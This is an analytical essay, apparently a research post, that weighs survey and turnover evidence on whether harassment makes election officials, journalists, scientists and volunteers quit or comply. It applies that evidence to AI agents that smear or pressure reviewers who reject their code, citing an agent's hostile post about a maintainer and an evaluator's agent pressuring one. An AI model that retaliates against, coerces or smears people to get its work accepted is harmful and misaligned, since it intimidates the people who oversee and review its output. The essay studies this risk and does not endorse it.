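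Tirelessness also has a less obvious effect. Suppose a group of human harassers can manage 50 attacks a year, spread over 1,000 reviewers who would each lose 500 if attacked. Each reviewer has a 5% chance of being attacked, so the expected loss is 25, and 250 of them leave. The same 50 attacks now fall on 750 people, which raises the chance to 6.7% and drives out another 83. Reviewers keep leaving until about 500 remain. If the group could manage even slightly more than 50 attacks, everyone would eventually leave.

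If agents attacked 5% of reviewers, however many there were, they would also drive out 250 people at the start. Their leaving wouldn't raise the 5% risk to the remaining 750, so no one else would leave. Having more reviewers wouldn't lower each one's risk either.

The absence of a grudge may matter most for whether people give in by resigning or by approving what the attacker wants. Someone who hates a reviewer may keep attacking even after getting their way, so the sensible response is to resign. An agent that is only trying to get its code accepted has no reason to attack after the reviewer accepts it, at least until its next request, so the reviewer has no need to resign. If so, agents would cause fewer resignations than human harassers do, but more approvals made under pressure, which nobody counts. The exception is an operator with a grudge, who can keep sending agents after the same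 person.

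## Whether attacked officials leave, and who replaces them

AI agents have publicly attacked too few people for researchers to measure how often targets resign. The best available substitute is data on American election and public health officials, who have faced a lot of harassment from people since 2020 and whose departures researchers have counted.

People often harass officials in ways that are more frightening than a hostile blog post by an AI agent. In *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026) analysed 50 newspaper articles about health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic and found 28 violent threats and eight violent acts, but only eight cases of harassment on social media. One motorist twice tried to run an official off the road at more than 70 miles an hour.

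Many of the attackers also had the backing of a political movement with power over the officials' jobs. Glenn and colleagues counted 11 firings in the same articles. An AI agent that attacks a reviewer doesn't have that power.

Officials can sometimes find out who attacked them. According to *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a report by the advocacy group Issue One, courts have convicted people from at least ten states of threatening election officials since the 2020 election. A jury awarded two Georgia election workers $148 million in a defamation case against Rudy Giuliani. Someone attacked by an AI agent whose operator is anonymous has little hope of getting a conviction or damages.

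These attacks carry physical danger and have political power behind them, which should make officials quicker to leave than a maintainer whom an agent has insulted. But unlike volunteers, officials usually give up a salary when they quit.

### How many officials report attacks, and how many plan to leave

In early 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, emailed 8,760 local election officials, and about one in ten (834) replied. In its *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), 32% of respondents said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. This category is broad because the survey counts demeaning comments that upset or belittle someone as abuse. Officials who reported threats had most often received them in person or over the phone.

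Other surveys give very different totals. The Elections and Voting Information Center at Reed College found that about 25% of officials had experienced abuse, harassment or threats in the two years before its 2022 survey. In its 2024 survey, about 60% reported harassment and about 30% reported threats. The questions differ, and officials with a bad experience may be more likely to answer, so nobody knows precisely how common the attacks are. These surveys also mostly reach people who still have the job, so they probably miss officials who resigned after being threatened.

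Surveys of officials' plans don't show how many actually leave. *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, a study by Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024) for the Bipartisan Policy Center, describes two such surveys. In a 2022 Brennan Center survey of 596 officials, about 20% said they intended to leave before the 2024 presidential election. In a 2023 survey of 886 officials by Reed College researchers, 40% said they planned to retire before the 2026 election.

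The 20% doesn't look exaggerated, even though people may threaten to quit more often than they actually quit. A separate study of 28 states, which Ferrer and colleagues also cite, found that 26% of officials left in the two years to 2023, up from 21% in the two years to 2021.

The match between plans and departures may be partly luck, because some officials leave without planning to. Those who lose an election or die in office also count as departures. Suppose that 20 of 100 officials say they will leave, but only 10 of them do, along with 15 of the 80 who meant to stay. The 25 actual departures would be close to the 20 planned, even though the plans of 10 leavers and 15 stayers turned out wrong. To check, a researcher would have to follow the same officials from the survey to the next election.

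Surveys of serving officials also miss people who never apply, and nobody knows how many capable people have considered the job and decided against it. In the 2024 Reed College survey, 22% of officials said they would encourage their own children to go into election administration, down from 41% in 2020. The drop fits the prediction that attacks discourage people from taking up a role, but the question only measures what officials say they would tell their children.

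### Whether the rise began before the threats

To measure actual departures, Ferrer and colleagues identified the 18,644 people who ran midterm and presidential elections in 6,290 counties and towns across the United States. They counted a post as having changed hands if someone else had held it four years earlier. This measure doesn't depend on survey answers, but it doesn't distinguish officials who resigned out of fear from those who retired happily.

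Turnover among voting officials was 28% in the four years to 2004 and 34% in the four years to 2020. It reached 39% in 2022 and 41% in 2024, according to an update reported in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (Parks, 2025). Nearly half of the rise therefore came before the campaign to overturn the November 2020 presidential election brought the wave of threats.

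Turnover rose somewhat faster than the old trend in the later years. Extending the 2004–2020 trend gives an expected turnover of about 35% in 2022, and actual turnover was 4 percentage points higher. Ferrer and colleagues found that this gap was larger than chance would explain and larger than any other recent departure from the trend, though turnover in 2016 was also 2.6 points above it. If the trend had continued at the same pace, it would have reached about 36% in 2024, when actual turnover was about 5 points higher.

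The national average doesn't show how turnover differs between large and small places. The table combines figures from Ferrer and colleagues with some from the update, as reported in Shorman's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds*. Each figure covers the four years ending in the year shown.

| Where the official worked | Earlier turnover | Later turnover |
|---|---|---|
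| Fewer than 100,000 voting-age residents | 27% (2004) | 40% (2024) |
| At least 100,000 voting-age residents | 31% (2018) | 46% (2024) |
| Battleground states in 2020 | 33% (2018) | 40% (2022) |
| Other states | 32% (2018) | 37% (2022) |

In small places, turnover rose slowly, starting long before the threats. In large places, it averaged about 35% from 2004 to 2020, with no clear rise, then jumped to 46% in 2022. Officials in large places also report far more harassment. In the 2022 Reed College survey, 67% of officials serving more than 250,000 residents reported it, compared with 20% of those serving fewer than 25,000.

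This is probably the best statistical evidence that harassment drives officials out. The timing fits, and turnover rose most where the abuse was worst. But the pandemic also began in 2020, and running an election during it may well have been hardest in big cities. The comparison between states is weaker evidence. Turnover rose by 7 points in battleground states and 5 points elsewhere, a difference that Ferrer and colleagues note could be due to chance or to the larger populations of battleground counties.

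### How many departures harassment caused

Ferrer and colleagues tested the link more directly by matching their turnover records to the 2023 survey. Turnover was about the same where officials reported harassment, or knew someone who had retired because of it, as where they did not. They did not consider this conclusive, since the survey wasn't designed for the purpose, but they thought it counted against the common view that harassment is a leading cause of turnover.

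The test could easily miss a real effect. If an official quit under threat in 2021, their replacement would have answered the 2023 survey, having had less time to attract abuse. The test also compares places with each other, so it would miss fear that spread evenly among them. The deterrence argument is mainly about people put off by threats against others. If a clerk in a quiet county resigned after reading about threats in Arizona, her county would be recorded as having turnover but no harassment.

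The turnover trend covers all officials, attacked or not, so we can use it to estimate how many left because of harassment. If harassment caused all of the turnover above the trend, it drove out roughly 250 to 300 of about 6,300 chief officials over four years, or about a tenth of all departures. If 25% of officials had suffered abuse, as the 2022 survey estimated, and only they left because of it, then about one in six of them did. If harassment also drove out officials who weren't attacked themselves, that share would be smaller.

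The true effect could be larger than these rough figures, because some officials may have stayed out of defiance or duty, and turnover might have stopped rising without the threats. But some of the extra departures must have had other causes. Age may be one, since 74% of officials were 50 or older in 2020, up from about 63% in the 2000s. Ferrer and colleagues found that 62% of officials aged 65 and over had left since 2020, compared with 36% of those aged 50 to 65. However, an ageing workforce explains a slow rise better than a sudden one, unless the threats persuaded people near retirement to leave early.

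Officials may also leave because of heavier workloads. Ferrer tested this in *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention* using the number of election days officials had to run each year from 2014 to 2020. Officials with more election days were no more likely to leave. This makes workload less plausible as a rival explanation, although counting election days misses much of what has made the job harder, such as new laws and cybersecurity.

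Issue One's figures sound more dramatic. It studied 414 counties in 11 Western states and found that half had lost at least one chief election official between November 2020 and November 2025. But its study covers five years, and Ferrer and colleagues' covers four. If t is the share of posts that change hands in four years, and the chance of leaving is the same every year, then the share in five years is

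1 − (1 − t)^(5/4)

At the national rate of 41%, this comes to about 48%, so the West is hardly unusual. Even the 2004 to 2020 average rate of 31% would give about 37%.

Issue One also found that about 76% of the departures were voluntary, while most of the rest came from term limits or lost elections. Votebeat's *Half of Western U.S. counties have lost top election officials since 2020* (2026) reported the study under a line that called turnover "driven largely by threats, stress, and burnout". The 76% figure doesn't show that, because voluntary departures include people who retired happily or found a better job.

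A comparison between counties is more informative. Officials seem to leave more often where people fight harder over the result. Issue One found turnover in 80% of the counties where the 2020 presidential vote was within 5 points, but in only 40% of those where the winner led by more than 50 points. Turnover differed much less between its largest and smallest counties (60% and 45%), so county size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Arizona probably inflates the 80% figure somewhat, because it is a battleground state where most counties have two chief election officials and therefore two chances to lose one.

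Some officials have cited personal attacks as a reason for leaving. Leslie Hoffman, the recorder of Yavapai County in Arizona, resigned in 2022 after nearly ten years and said that threats and harassment had contributed. "When you're being personally attacked, the character assassinations are terrible," she said. Geraldine Roll left a related job in Pinal County in 2023, citing ridicule, intimidation and attacks on her reputation and ethics. These cases most closely resemble a smear by an AI agent, because both officials complained about damage to their reputations as well as threats to their safety.

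### Health officials during the pandemic

In *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (2022), Ward, Stone and colleagues combined news reports with a national survey of local health departments covering March 2020 to January 2021. The survey had 583 respondents, according to Downing (2022). Respondents reported at least 1,499 harassment experiences across 57% of the departments that answered. The researchers also found 222 health officials nationally who had left their positions, 36% of them "alongside reports of harassment".

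That makes about 80 people whose departure came with a report of harassment, though harassment may not have caused them all to leave. To estimate its effect, we would need to know how many harassed and unharassed officials stayed, so that we could compare how often each group left.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 officials, 100 leave, 36 of whom had been harassed. If 250 of the 1,000 were harassed, then 14% of the harassed left but only 9% of the others, so harassment looks like a cause. If 500 were harassed, then 7% of the harassed left and 13% of the others, so harassed officials look more determined to stay. The 36% is the same in both cases. The survey's 57% doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it counts departments with at least one incident, and one department may employ hundreds of people.

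NACCHO, the national association of local health departments, compared harassed and unharassed workers in *Harassment Targeting Local Public Health Associated with Dire Outcomes* (2022). It found that almost one in six local health department employees had experienced harassment during the pandemic, and that these employees were more likely than the rest to intend to resign. This is the right comparison for testing whether harassment makes officials leave, but the study measured whether employees intended to resign, not whether they did.

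Glenn and colleagues looked for departures caused by harassment and coded 28 cases in which officials resigned rather than face more of it. They warn against treating the counts as a measure of how common this was. Their search terms included words for both harassment and resignation, so they were bound to find cases where the two went together.

Even a clear statement from the official may not isolate the cause. One director said she was resigning to protect her children, but she had also received a promising job offer as a nurse. Another had worked 10 to 12 hours a day for 90 days in a row and said she could have handled that without the harassment. In the earlier model of why people leave, the long hours had lowered the value of her role, and the attacks were then enough to make her leave. The harassment was therefore only part of the cause of her resignation. A volunteer maintainer who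 already has too many pull requests could be in a similar position.

### Who took over

All these departures are consistent with the local-harm view if competent people replaced the officials who left. In the places Ferrer and colleagues studied, someone ran every election, but they included only places where they could name the official at every election since 2000. They also checked only every two years, so they would have missed a post that stood empty for eight months between checks.

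The replacements were often experienced. Parks reports that close to 60% had worked in elections before and almost 80% had worked in government. Ferrer and colleagues matched survey answers to turnover records and found that officials who had taken over since 2022 had more than eight years in the elections field on average. In places with more than 100,000 voting-age residents, where turnover had jumped, the newcomers had 11 years of experience before they started.

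Issue One's 2023 study of the same Western states, *The High Cost of High Turnover*, seems to contradict this. In the 161 counties with new chief officials, typical experience fell from about eight years to about one. The findings probably differ because Issue One counted years in the top job, while Ferrer and colleagues counted years in the field. Someone who becomes chief after ten years as a deputy would, a year later, have one year of experience by Issue One's measure and 11 by Ferrer's. Years in the field are probably the better measure for everyday work, but years in the top job may matter more when a politician demands something improper, because a deputy could leave such demands to the boss.

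The loss of experience is clearer over a longer period. Shorman reports that in 2006, 60% of chief officials had been in the role for at least six years, and that by 2024 the share had fallen to 47%. About 40% of the officials who ran the 2024 election had never run a presidential election in that place.

Many election offices also have deputies who can take over, and 43 states offer training for election administrators. Other gatekeepers may lack these advantages. But in a 2020 survey, 34% of jurisdictions had no full-time election staff and another 17% had the equivalent of one full-time worker. When a clerk in one of these jurisdictions quits, there may be no deputy to promote.

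A replacement can also be less willing to resist the people who drove out the previous official, which a count of filled posts would not show. In Shasta County, California, Cathy Darling Allen retired in 2024 after nearly 20 years, because she had heart failure and needed to avoid the stress of the job. Her successor resigned for health reasons within a year. The county's board of supervisors then appointed Clint Curtis, who, according to Issue One, has embraced fringe theories associated with the election denier movement.

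This possibility supports the deterrence argument more for public offices than for software. A political movement can win seats on the board that appoints the next official, but an AI agent can't choose who replaces a maintainer who refused its code. The agent's operator could still volunteer for the job, particularly if the project badly needs help.

### Whether the work got worse

In a preliminary analysis, Ferrer and colleagues found no discernible fall in voter participation where the chief official had changed. Parks adds that almost nine in ten voters thought the 2024 election was run well, despite the highest turnover of election officials in at least 25 years. Both results favour the local-harm view. If losing officials badly damaged election offices, one would expect some sign of it by now, such as long queues or missing ballots that kept people from voting.

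But the participation result covers turnover of every kind, and most officials leave for ordinary reasons. A clerk who plans her retirement can train her successor, while one who resigns after a threatening phone call may not get the chance. The average could therefore show little harm even if departures under attack did real damage. Voters are also poor judges of work they don't see, and a national survey can't show whether counties that lost officials did worse than those that kept them.

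Pinal County made election errors during a period of rapid turnover, then recovered. Its elections director left in 2021 for a job with the state of Nevada, and each of the next three directors lasted less than seven months. In 2022 a programming error led to misprinted ballots, and the county later certified results that contained errors. After Roll resigned, the supervisors put elections under the county recorder, who ran the 2024 election without major problems. The first departure had nothing to do with harassment, so the errors are evidence that rapid turnover can damage election work whatever the reason for the turnover.

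None of these measures shows whether officials still refuse improper requests. In Cochise County, Arizona, the supervisors illegally asked the elections director, Lisa Marra, to release ballots from her custody for a hand count. After a stand-off she resigned in early 2023, describing her working environment as "physically and emotionally threatening". Four more people, one of them an interim director, held the job over the next two and a half years. If one of them had been more willing to hand over the ballots, turnout might have been the same. To detect such leniency, a researcher would have to compare how officials in heavily harassed counties and in quiet ones respond to the same improper request.

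## Whether attacked journalists and scientists fall silent

Turnover figures don't capture election officials who stay in office but quietly give in. Journalists and scientists should be easier to study, because much of their work is public and anyone can count how often they publish before and after an attack. Most researchers have instead asked them whether attacks changed what they say, and a large share say yes.

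### What journalists report

The best-known survey is *The Chilling*, which UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists published in 2021. It covered 901 journalists from 125 countries and included interviews with 173 journalists and experts (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2022). UN Women then commissioned a successor, which ran from August to November 2025 and also covered activists and writers. Its first report, *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), reports how many of the 641 women surveyed had experienced online violence, which includes harassment, threats and sexist disinformation. The second report, also titled *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), describes how the women reacted.

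| Respondents | Censor themselves on social media | Censor themselves at work |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 45% | 22% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 43% | 20% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 50% | 26% |

The second column, self-censorship at work, matters more for gatekeeping, because a reporter who stops giving her opinions on social media but still publishes a story about a polluting factory is doing her job. In each group, only about half as many women censored themselves at work as on social media. Still, 22% of the women journalists censored themselves at work, which is a large share. The survey doesn't show whether they dropped a word or a whole investigation.

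The share of women journalists who censored themselves on social media rose from 30% in 2020 to about 45% in 2025. The share exposed to online violence hardly changed, rising from 73% to 75%. Perhaps the attacks became more frightening, since the share who linked online violence to offline abuse or attacks rose from 20% to 42%.

The rise in self-censorship could also come partly from a change in who answered. Posetti and colleagues recruited through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO and similar organisations, and asked respondents to pass the survey on. They warn that the results are "not generalizable". They also invited people from the 2020 survey who had agreed to take part in further research, and who may have cared more about the subject than the rest. The rise was statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for a change in the kind of person who responds.

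About 24% of the women, and 19% of the journalists among them, said AI had played some part in the abuse they experienced. These figures depend on the women's own judgement, and it's often hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote an insult. They also include abuse by people who used AI as a tool, such as to make fake sexual images, which is quite different from an AI agent retaliating after a refusal. The two reports don't compare women who experienced AI-assisted abuse with women who experienced other abuse, so they don't show whether AI's involvement makes people more likely to go quiet.

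One respondent, an environmental journalist in India, was falsely called a traitor in thousands of WhatsApp messages. "We have begun to self-censor, withdrawing from investigative reporting," the journalist wrote, explaining that local political operatives who had seen the messages confronted the journalist's relatives. An AI agent can produce thousands of such messages, but to have the same effect it needs people nearby who will act on them.

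Most journalists probably experience much less abuse than this. *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* (Burke-Moore, 2024) used language models to label 45.5 million tweets aimed at 4,602 British MPs, footballers and journalists, so its results don't depend on what people remember. Journalists were the most likely to receive abuse after controlling for other factors, but in all three groups a few people received most of it. A survey that spreads through networks concerned with online violence will probably over-represent those few. Being male also predicted more abuse, so surveys of women alone leave out many targets.

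### What scientists report

In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about Covid-19. Seven in ten reported negative consequences, and a majority reported attacks on their credibility, according to Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021). AI agents could copy attacks on credibility more easily than the other kinds of abuse. But 22% of the scientists had also received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% had received death threats, so it's hard to say which kind of attack changed their minds about speaking.

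Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, reported that about 60% of the international respondents, and 40% in an Australian version of the survey, said attacks had affected their willingness to speak to the media. That could mean anything from refusing all interviews to avoiding one hostile radio host. The scientists also described their experiences with the media as largely positive.

According to IFLScience, the survey reached scientists through science media centres, which put reporters in touch with experts. It therefore left out scientists who had never dared to give an interview, and probably missed some who had stopped early in the pandemic.

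Later surveys have similar problems. *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse* cites a 2019 survey in which 23% of 464 American physicians reported personal attacks on social media, and a 2022 survey in which 64% of 359 physicians, scientists and trainees reported harassment over their comments on Covid-19. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which reports the 2022 survey, recruited respondents on Twitter, where people who had been harassed on social media were especially likely to see the invitation and want to answer. The difference between the two figures is therefore not good evidence that harassment nearly tripled.

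*From visibility to vulnerability* (2026) surveyed scientists who had been attacked after publicising their work. About 22% reported anxiety or other psychological problems, while almost one in four said the attacks did not affect them. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021) points out that professional duties prevent harassed researchers from taking some of the usual precautions, such as becoming less visible. Professors who need to publish and teach can't disappear from the internet, which limits how far they can silence themselves but leaves them exposed to further attacks.

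The closest parallel to a failed smear is an older political controversy over research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Critics called the grants a waste of taxpayers' money, but the NIH defended every one and withdrew no funding, so the attack failed, much like the one on Shambaugh. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied the scientists who held the grants.

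Kempner surveyed 82 scientists and interviewed 30. About half of the sample said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics from their research. Four reportedly moved to more secure jobs.

This is a problem for the local-harm view, because the institution did what that view predicts and still lost some of the research. However, removing a word is a much smaller loss than dropping a topic, because a scientist who does the same study under a duller title avoids the critics and the public still gets the result. The serious loss comes from the quarter who dropped topics, provided that they did so because of the controversy and nobody else took the topics up.

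### How far a survey can mislead

People who have suffered attacks have more reason to answer a survey about attacks. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 journalists censor themselves. If 30% of those 200 answer the survey and only 10% of the other 800 do, the researchers receive 60 answers from journalists who censor themselves and 80 from those who don't. They would report a self-censorship rate of 43% when the true rate is 20%.

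Surveys can also underestimate the effect if they miss people who have already left, as with the election officials. Someone who has quit social media because of abuse won't see a survey invitation posted there.

Self-reports are also hard to interpret because people have to judge what they would have said if nobody had attacked them. A virologist who gave forty interviews in 2020 and five in 2022 might blame abuse for the drop when the cause was that reporters had lost interest in viruses. None of these surveys includes a comparison group of similar people who had faced no attacks, which would show how much interviews fell anyway.

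### Posting before and after an attack

*The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with the UNESCO report, looks at what journalists did after attacks rather than relying on their own accounts. It draws on about 3.1 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, made up of posts by 13 women journalists and the replies they received. All 13 wrote in English and had at least 11,000 followers; five were from China and three from India.

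Two people hand-labelled about 5,000 replies per journalist as attacks, support or neither. They agreed on only 70% of the first batch, then discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. The researchers trained a model on these labels and used it to sort the rest of the replies. In tests it matched the human labels 82% of the time.

They then measured how long each journalist waited before posting again. The median wait was about 46 hours, both after posts that drew no attacks and after posts where attacks made up less than 20% of the replies. When attacks made up more than 80%, the journalists typically waited about 23.5 hours longer.

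A statistical test found that the difference was very unlikely to be chance, but the attacks may not have caused it. The figure pools all 13 journalists, who differed enormously in how much they posted. Suppose one journalist posts every 24 hours and draws heavy attacks on 10 of her 100 posts, while another posts every 72 hours and draws them on 50 of her 100. The average wait is 64 hours after a heavily attacked post and 41 hours after the others, so attacks appear to delay posting by 23 hours even though neither journalist ever changes her schedule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some journalists may simply post less often, and that political events or editorial schedules could also affect the timing.

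Another problem is that the 80% threshold favors posts with few replies. Only about one in eight replies was an attack, so a post with hundreds of replies would rarely pass the threshold, but a post with a single reply passes whenever that reply is hostile. Many of the "heavily attacked" posts may therefore have drawn only one or two hostile replies, in a week when the journalist was posting less anyway. Wang and colleagues also describe one of their charts inconsistently, saying in one place that the waits after heavy attacks were longer and in another that they were slightly shorter.

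Even if the delay is real, a journalist who posts a day later about the same corrupt minister has barely been silenced. The study would count her as unaffected if she posted on schedule but switched to a harmless subject, even though the attackers would have got what they wanted. A better test would compare the subjects each journalist covered before and after attacks, in published articles as well as tweets.

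A study of Wikipedia editors has a stronger design, and its subjects are unpaid volunteers, like the maintainers of matplotlib. The researchers summarized it in an article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023). They collected 57 million comments left for 8.5 million editors over 20 years, in six languages, and used an algorithm to find the toxic ones, such as insults and threats. They compared each editor's activity before and after a toxic comment, and compared these editors with similar ones who had received an ordinary comment. A general decline in enthusiasm for Wikipedia would affect both groups, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

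A single toxic comment could reduce an editor's activity by an average of about 1.2 days in the short term. The average could be this small even if some editors quit. For example, if nine out of ten editors carry on as before and the tenth, who would have edited on 12 more days, quits, the average loss is 1.2 days.

The total is modest either way. On English Wikipedia, 80,307 users had received at least one toxic comment. If each lost 1.2 days once, the total loss would be about 96,000 days over two decades, or 4,800 a year. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* reports more than 120,000 active editors on the English edition, so the loss is about one day a year for every 25 active editors. The true figure would be higher if repeated insults do further damage.

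The paper's title rightly says "associated", because editors often get insulted in the middle of a quarrel, and the quarrel might have put them off without the insult. The similar editors they were compared with got ordinary comments, which don't usually come with a quarrel. The study is still much better evidence than a survey, and it suggests that even mild hostility makes volunteers do somewhat less. It doesn't show whether the insulted editors avoided the articles they were insulted over, which would be the closest equivalent to a maintainer who stops reviewing code from agents.

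### Reviewers whose names are known

Leniency is easier to study in peer review, where experts advise a journal on whether to publish a paper. Many journals hide reviewers' names from authors, so an AI agent whose paper was rejected would not know which reviewer to smear. It could guess wrong and harm someone who had nothing to do with the decision. It could also attack the editor, whose name is usually on the rejection. To avoid this, an editor might send a weak paper out for review instead of rejecting it immediately, which would look like diligence.

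In a trial at the medical journal BMJ, published in 1999, van Rooyen and colleagues randomly chose some reviewers and asked them to reveal their identities to the papers' authors. These reviewers were more likely to decline the job than those who would stay anonymous. Those who accepted wrote reviews of about the same quality as anonymous reviewers did, and were not significantly more likely to recommend publication.

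A trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, published in 2000, also found that reviewers were more lenient when they signed their reviews. Walsh and colleagues asked reviewers whether they would agree to sign. Among those who agreed, they randomly assigned papers to signed or unsigned review. The signed reviews were better and more courteous, and reviewers who signed recommended publication more often. The most nervous reviewers had presumably refused at the start, so the effect on reviewers in general might be larger.

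The signed recommendations may not have been too generous. Anonymous reviewers can be needlessly harsh, and a reviewer who has to sign may read the paper more carefully and find more to like. To show that leniency did harm, a researcher would have to find that the extra papers reviewers recommended were worse.

Nobody attacked the reviewers in either trial. A named reviewer normally fears that the author will one day sit on a committee that decides the reviewer's grant or promotion. An AI agent doesn't sit on such committees, but it can publish an accusation that their members might read. The trials therefore make it plausible that some gatekeepers would be more lenient if they expected retaliation, but they don't show how many would do so for fear of a smear. They also suggest that some people would decline to review, which would be hard for a journal to notice if it already has trouble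 finding reviewers.

### Colleagues who were not attacked

There is fairly good evidence that attacks make their targets hold back, even if the survey figures are too high. The evidence about onlookers, on whom the deterrence argument mostly depends, is much thinner. The UN Women survey covered women's reactions to online violence they had experienced themselves, so it couldn't detect a reporter who went quiet after seeing a colleague attacked. Kempner's respondents were also targets themselves, scientists whose own grants had been attacked.

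*Public backlash against science communicators* comes closest to showing whether attacks silence people. It draws on interviews about hostility towards scientists who speak in public, and every participant reported or assumed that individual scientists had censored themselves. Some described colleagues who had abandoned contested research, while others knew of people who had only turned down particular interviews or left a platform. One participant in Australia knew a researcher who no longer attended community events.

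Participants were describing other people's behaviour, and could easily have assumed that a busy colleague was frightened. It is also often unclear whether the scientists who withdrew had been attacked themselves. Participants rarely described the self-censorship as total or permanent, and several said that scientists who had withdrawn later returned. If that is typical, counting withdrawals a month after an attack would overstate the lasting damage.

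Some participants also noticed that the most visible scientists tend to be the ones who can put up with sustained hostility. The public would then hear from a narrower range of experts, and a newspaper editor looking for someone to interview might not notice that anyone was missing.

Many people around a target may never learn of the attacks. *From visibility to vulnerability* found that 55% of the women and 43% of the men had told nobody about them. Colleagues who don't know about an attack can't offer support. They are more likely to learn of public smears, which they can find for themselves.

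The Wikipedia data could provide a better test, because editors receive these comments on public pages. A researcher could find editors who had recently written on the same page as someone who then received a toxic comment, and compare their activity over the following weeks with that of similar editors whose pages had stayed civil. If the onlookers also became less active, the original comparison might have underestimated the harm, because some of the editors it treated as unaffected would have been onlookers.

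## Which gatekeeping roles are most exposed to AI agents

People mostly attack journalists and scientists for what they say in public. An AI agent's target is more likely to be someone who rejected its work, and that person may have no public profile. Six features of a role affect how likely the agent is to attack, how much the attack would hurt, and what others would lose if the person gave in.

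### What makes a role exposed

An agent that retaliates without instructions can only attack people it has dealt with. Someone who handles hundreds of requests from agents each year is therefore at more risk than someone who handles none. The number of requests matters much less if an operator orders the attack, because an operator can tell an agent to target anyone.

Gatekeepers are also more exposed when decisions go out under their own names, because an agent can easily identify whom to blame. When a decision goes out in the name of a committee or an agency, the agent has to guess who was responsible, and the members share whatever criticism follows.

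The harm a smear can do depends partly on how much information about its target is online. Rathbun built its post from Shambaugh's public record of contributions and from personal information it found elsewhere. An editor known only by a username gives an agent much less material, and an employer who searches for the editor's real name won't find the post. The most vulnerable people are probably those with enough online for an agent to use but not enough to outweigh what it writes.

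An employer or a lawyer can answer the accusation, and an employer can also pay for advice and tell the target that their job is safe. Employers don't always protect the target, though, and some health officials lost their jobs during the pandemic after attacks on them. But a volunteer's employer is usually unconnected to the volunteer role and may come across the accusation without knowing anything about the dispute.

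The harder a gatekeeper is to replace, the more the institution loses if they leave, and the more the damage spreads beyond the target. How hard they are to replace has little to do with how frightened they are.

Finally, some gatekeepers can give in to a threat without anybody noticing. The less someone risks by giving in, the smaller the threat needed to make them do it. A journal referee who recommends a weak paper in a confidential report runs almost no risk, whereas an election official who illegally hands over ballots may face prosecution.

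The table rates seven roles on these criteria. "High" always means more exposed, and (j) marks an entry based on judgement rather than a study or documented case.

| Role | Deals with agents | One name on the decision | Searchable life | Lacks backing | Hard to replace | Can give in unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source maintainers | High | High | High | High | High | High (j) |
| Peer reviewers | Medium (j) | Low | High (j) | Medium (j) | Medium (j) | High |
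| Content moderators and wiki editors | High (j) | Low (j) | Low (j) | Medium (j) | Low (j) | Medium (j) |
| Journalists | Medium (j) | High (j) | High (j) | Medium (j) | Medium (j) | High |
| Local officials | Low (j) | High | Medium (j) | Medium (j) | Medium | Medium (j) |
| Regulators | Low (j) | Low (j) | Medium (j) | Low (j) | Medium (j) | High (j) |
| Evaluators of AI systems | High | Low | Medium (j) | Low | High (j) | Medium (j) |

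Counting a role's high ratings would be misleading, because a low rating in one column can cancel them out. A peer reviewer's personal information may be very easy to find online, but that hardly matters if the author never learns who wrote the review. Evaluators deal with agents all day, but AISI published its findings about the July incident in its own name, and the person its agent pressured was an outside maintainer.

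The ratings in the first column are the most likely to change. If people start using agents to file planning objections or licence applications, local officials and regulators will deal with agents far more often. Some rows also combine people in very different positions, such as paid moderators at large companies, who have an employer, and Wikipedia volunteers, who don't.

Maintainers are the only group that rates high throughout, and also the group with the best evidence.

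### How much AI-generated work reaches maintainers

The maintainers of FastAPI, a tool for building web services, describe low-effort AI submissions as "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort", according to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026). A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for such a flood in 294 widely used projects. They extended the trends from 2023 and 2024 to predict activity in 2025. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, about 520 extra a week in total and fewer than two per project on average. Some projects had a much steeper rise. At Kibana, a tool for displaying data, the weekly average went from 364 to 545.

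The acceptance rate for pull requests was only about 1% below the prediction overall, but 18% below it for one-time contributors. These contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra requests, so most of the increase came from repeat contributors, although many maintainers blame strangers who submit AI-written code and vanish. The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025, because there was no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI.

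Figures for 2026 show a steeper rise from a low base. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 342 in May, then stayed about level through July.

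Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any requests that maintainers closed using one of the search terms, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total. The true number of bad requests must be higher, since the count leaves out those closed without one of these terms. Some of the growth may have come from the word "slop" becoming fashionable.

AI-assisted bug reports, by contrast, have improved as they have become more common. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, used language models to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. The share with some sign of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-assisted reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the share they confirmed as genuine rose by about five percentage points a quarter.

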